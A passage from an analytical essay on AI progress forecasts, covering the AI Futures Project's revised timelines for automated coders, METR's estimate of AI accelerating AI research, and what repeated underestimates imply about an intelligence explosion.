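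New data on time horizons explained much of the April change, but some of it came from a revised judgement about how much ability an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo had assumed that it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he lowered this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that revision alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

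METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February they had judged the same measure to be behind it. If nobody deliberately slows development, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

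This is a large change in less than three months. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. Several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But much of the evidence comes from one company, and the figure of 1.7 would drop to about 1.4 if AI caused only half as much of the acceleration as METR guessed.

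### Does underestimating AI make an explosion more likely?

The wrong forecasts were mostly about when AI would reach some level of ability or revenue. These errors are a good reason to expect AI to automate research sooner than the same forecasters thought, but they are much weaker evidence about whether automated research would then keep speeding itself up.

Forecasters can repeatedly underestimate AI progress even without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every four months only because companies keep buying more chips, while forecasters assume that it doubles every seven. After 18 months it will have grown about 23-fold instead of the sixfold they expected, so they will have underestimated it by a factor of nearly four.

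Barnett put a subtler version of the argument to Erdil in 2025. He asked whether someone whose forecast dates keep getting earlier should "update all the way" and adopt the earlier date now. The principle is sound, because someone who expects next year's evidence to bring their estimate forward already has a reason to bring it forward today. Erdil answered that he had not changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased.

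His dates for automating remote work have since kept getting earlier. He gave 40 years in 2023, about 30 in the podcast with Barnett, 2045 in the conversation with Patel, and now 2040 for full automation. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a one in eight chance of all three bringing the date forward. The revisions are mild evidence that he has been too cautious, though we can't infer from them by how much. They also concern the automation of work in general, while his doubts about the loop rest on separate reasons, such as the role of compute in past progress.

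Before METR's report, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. If METR is right, AI's contribution to AI research has grown faster than even people who already expected an explosion thought it would. METR's estimate bears more directly on the feedback loop than surprising test scores do, but it is a single estimate, made while people still directed the research and compute was still growing.

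The coming year may not settle much either. If Erdil's chance of an explosion is 15% over three years, spread evenly, it is about 5% a year. If we also treat the explosion he forecasts and the superintelligence Christiano forecasts as the same event, its arrival within a year would favour Christiano's estimate by more than six to one. If it doesn't arrive, that would favour Erdil's by only about 1.4 to one, because Christiano also thinks a year without superintelligence is more likely. Christiano's forecast will not apply if developers deliberately slow down.
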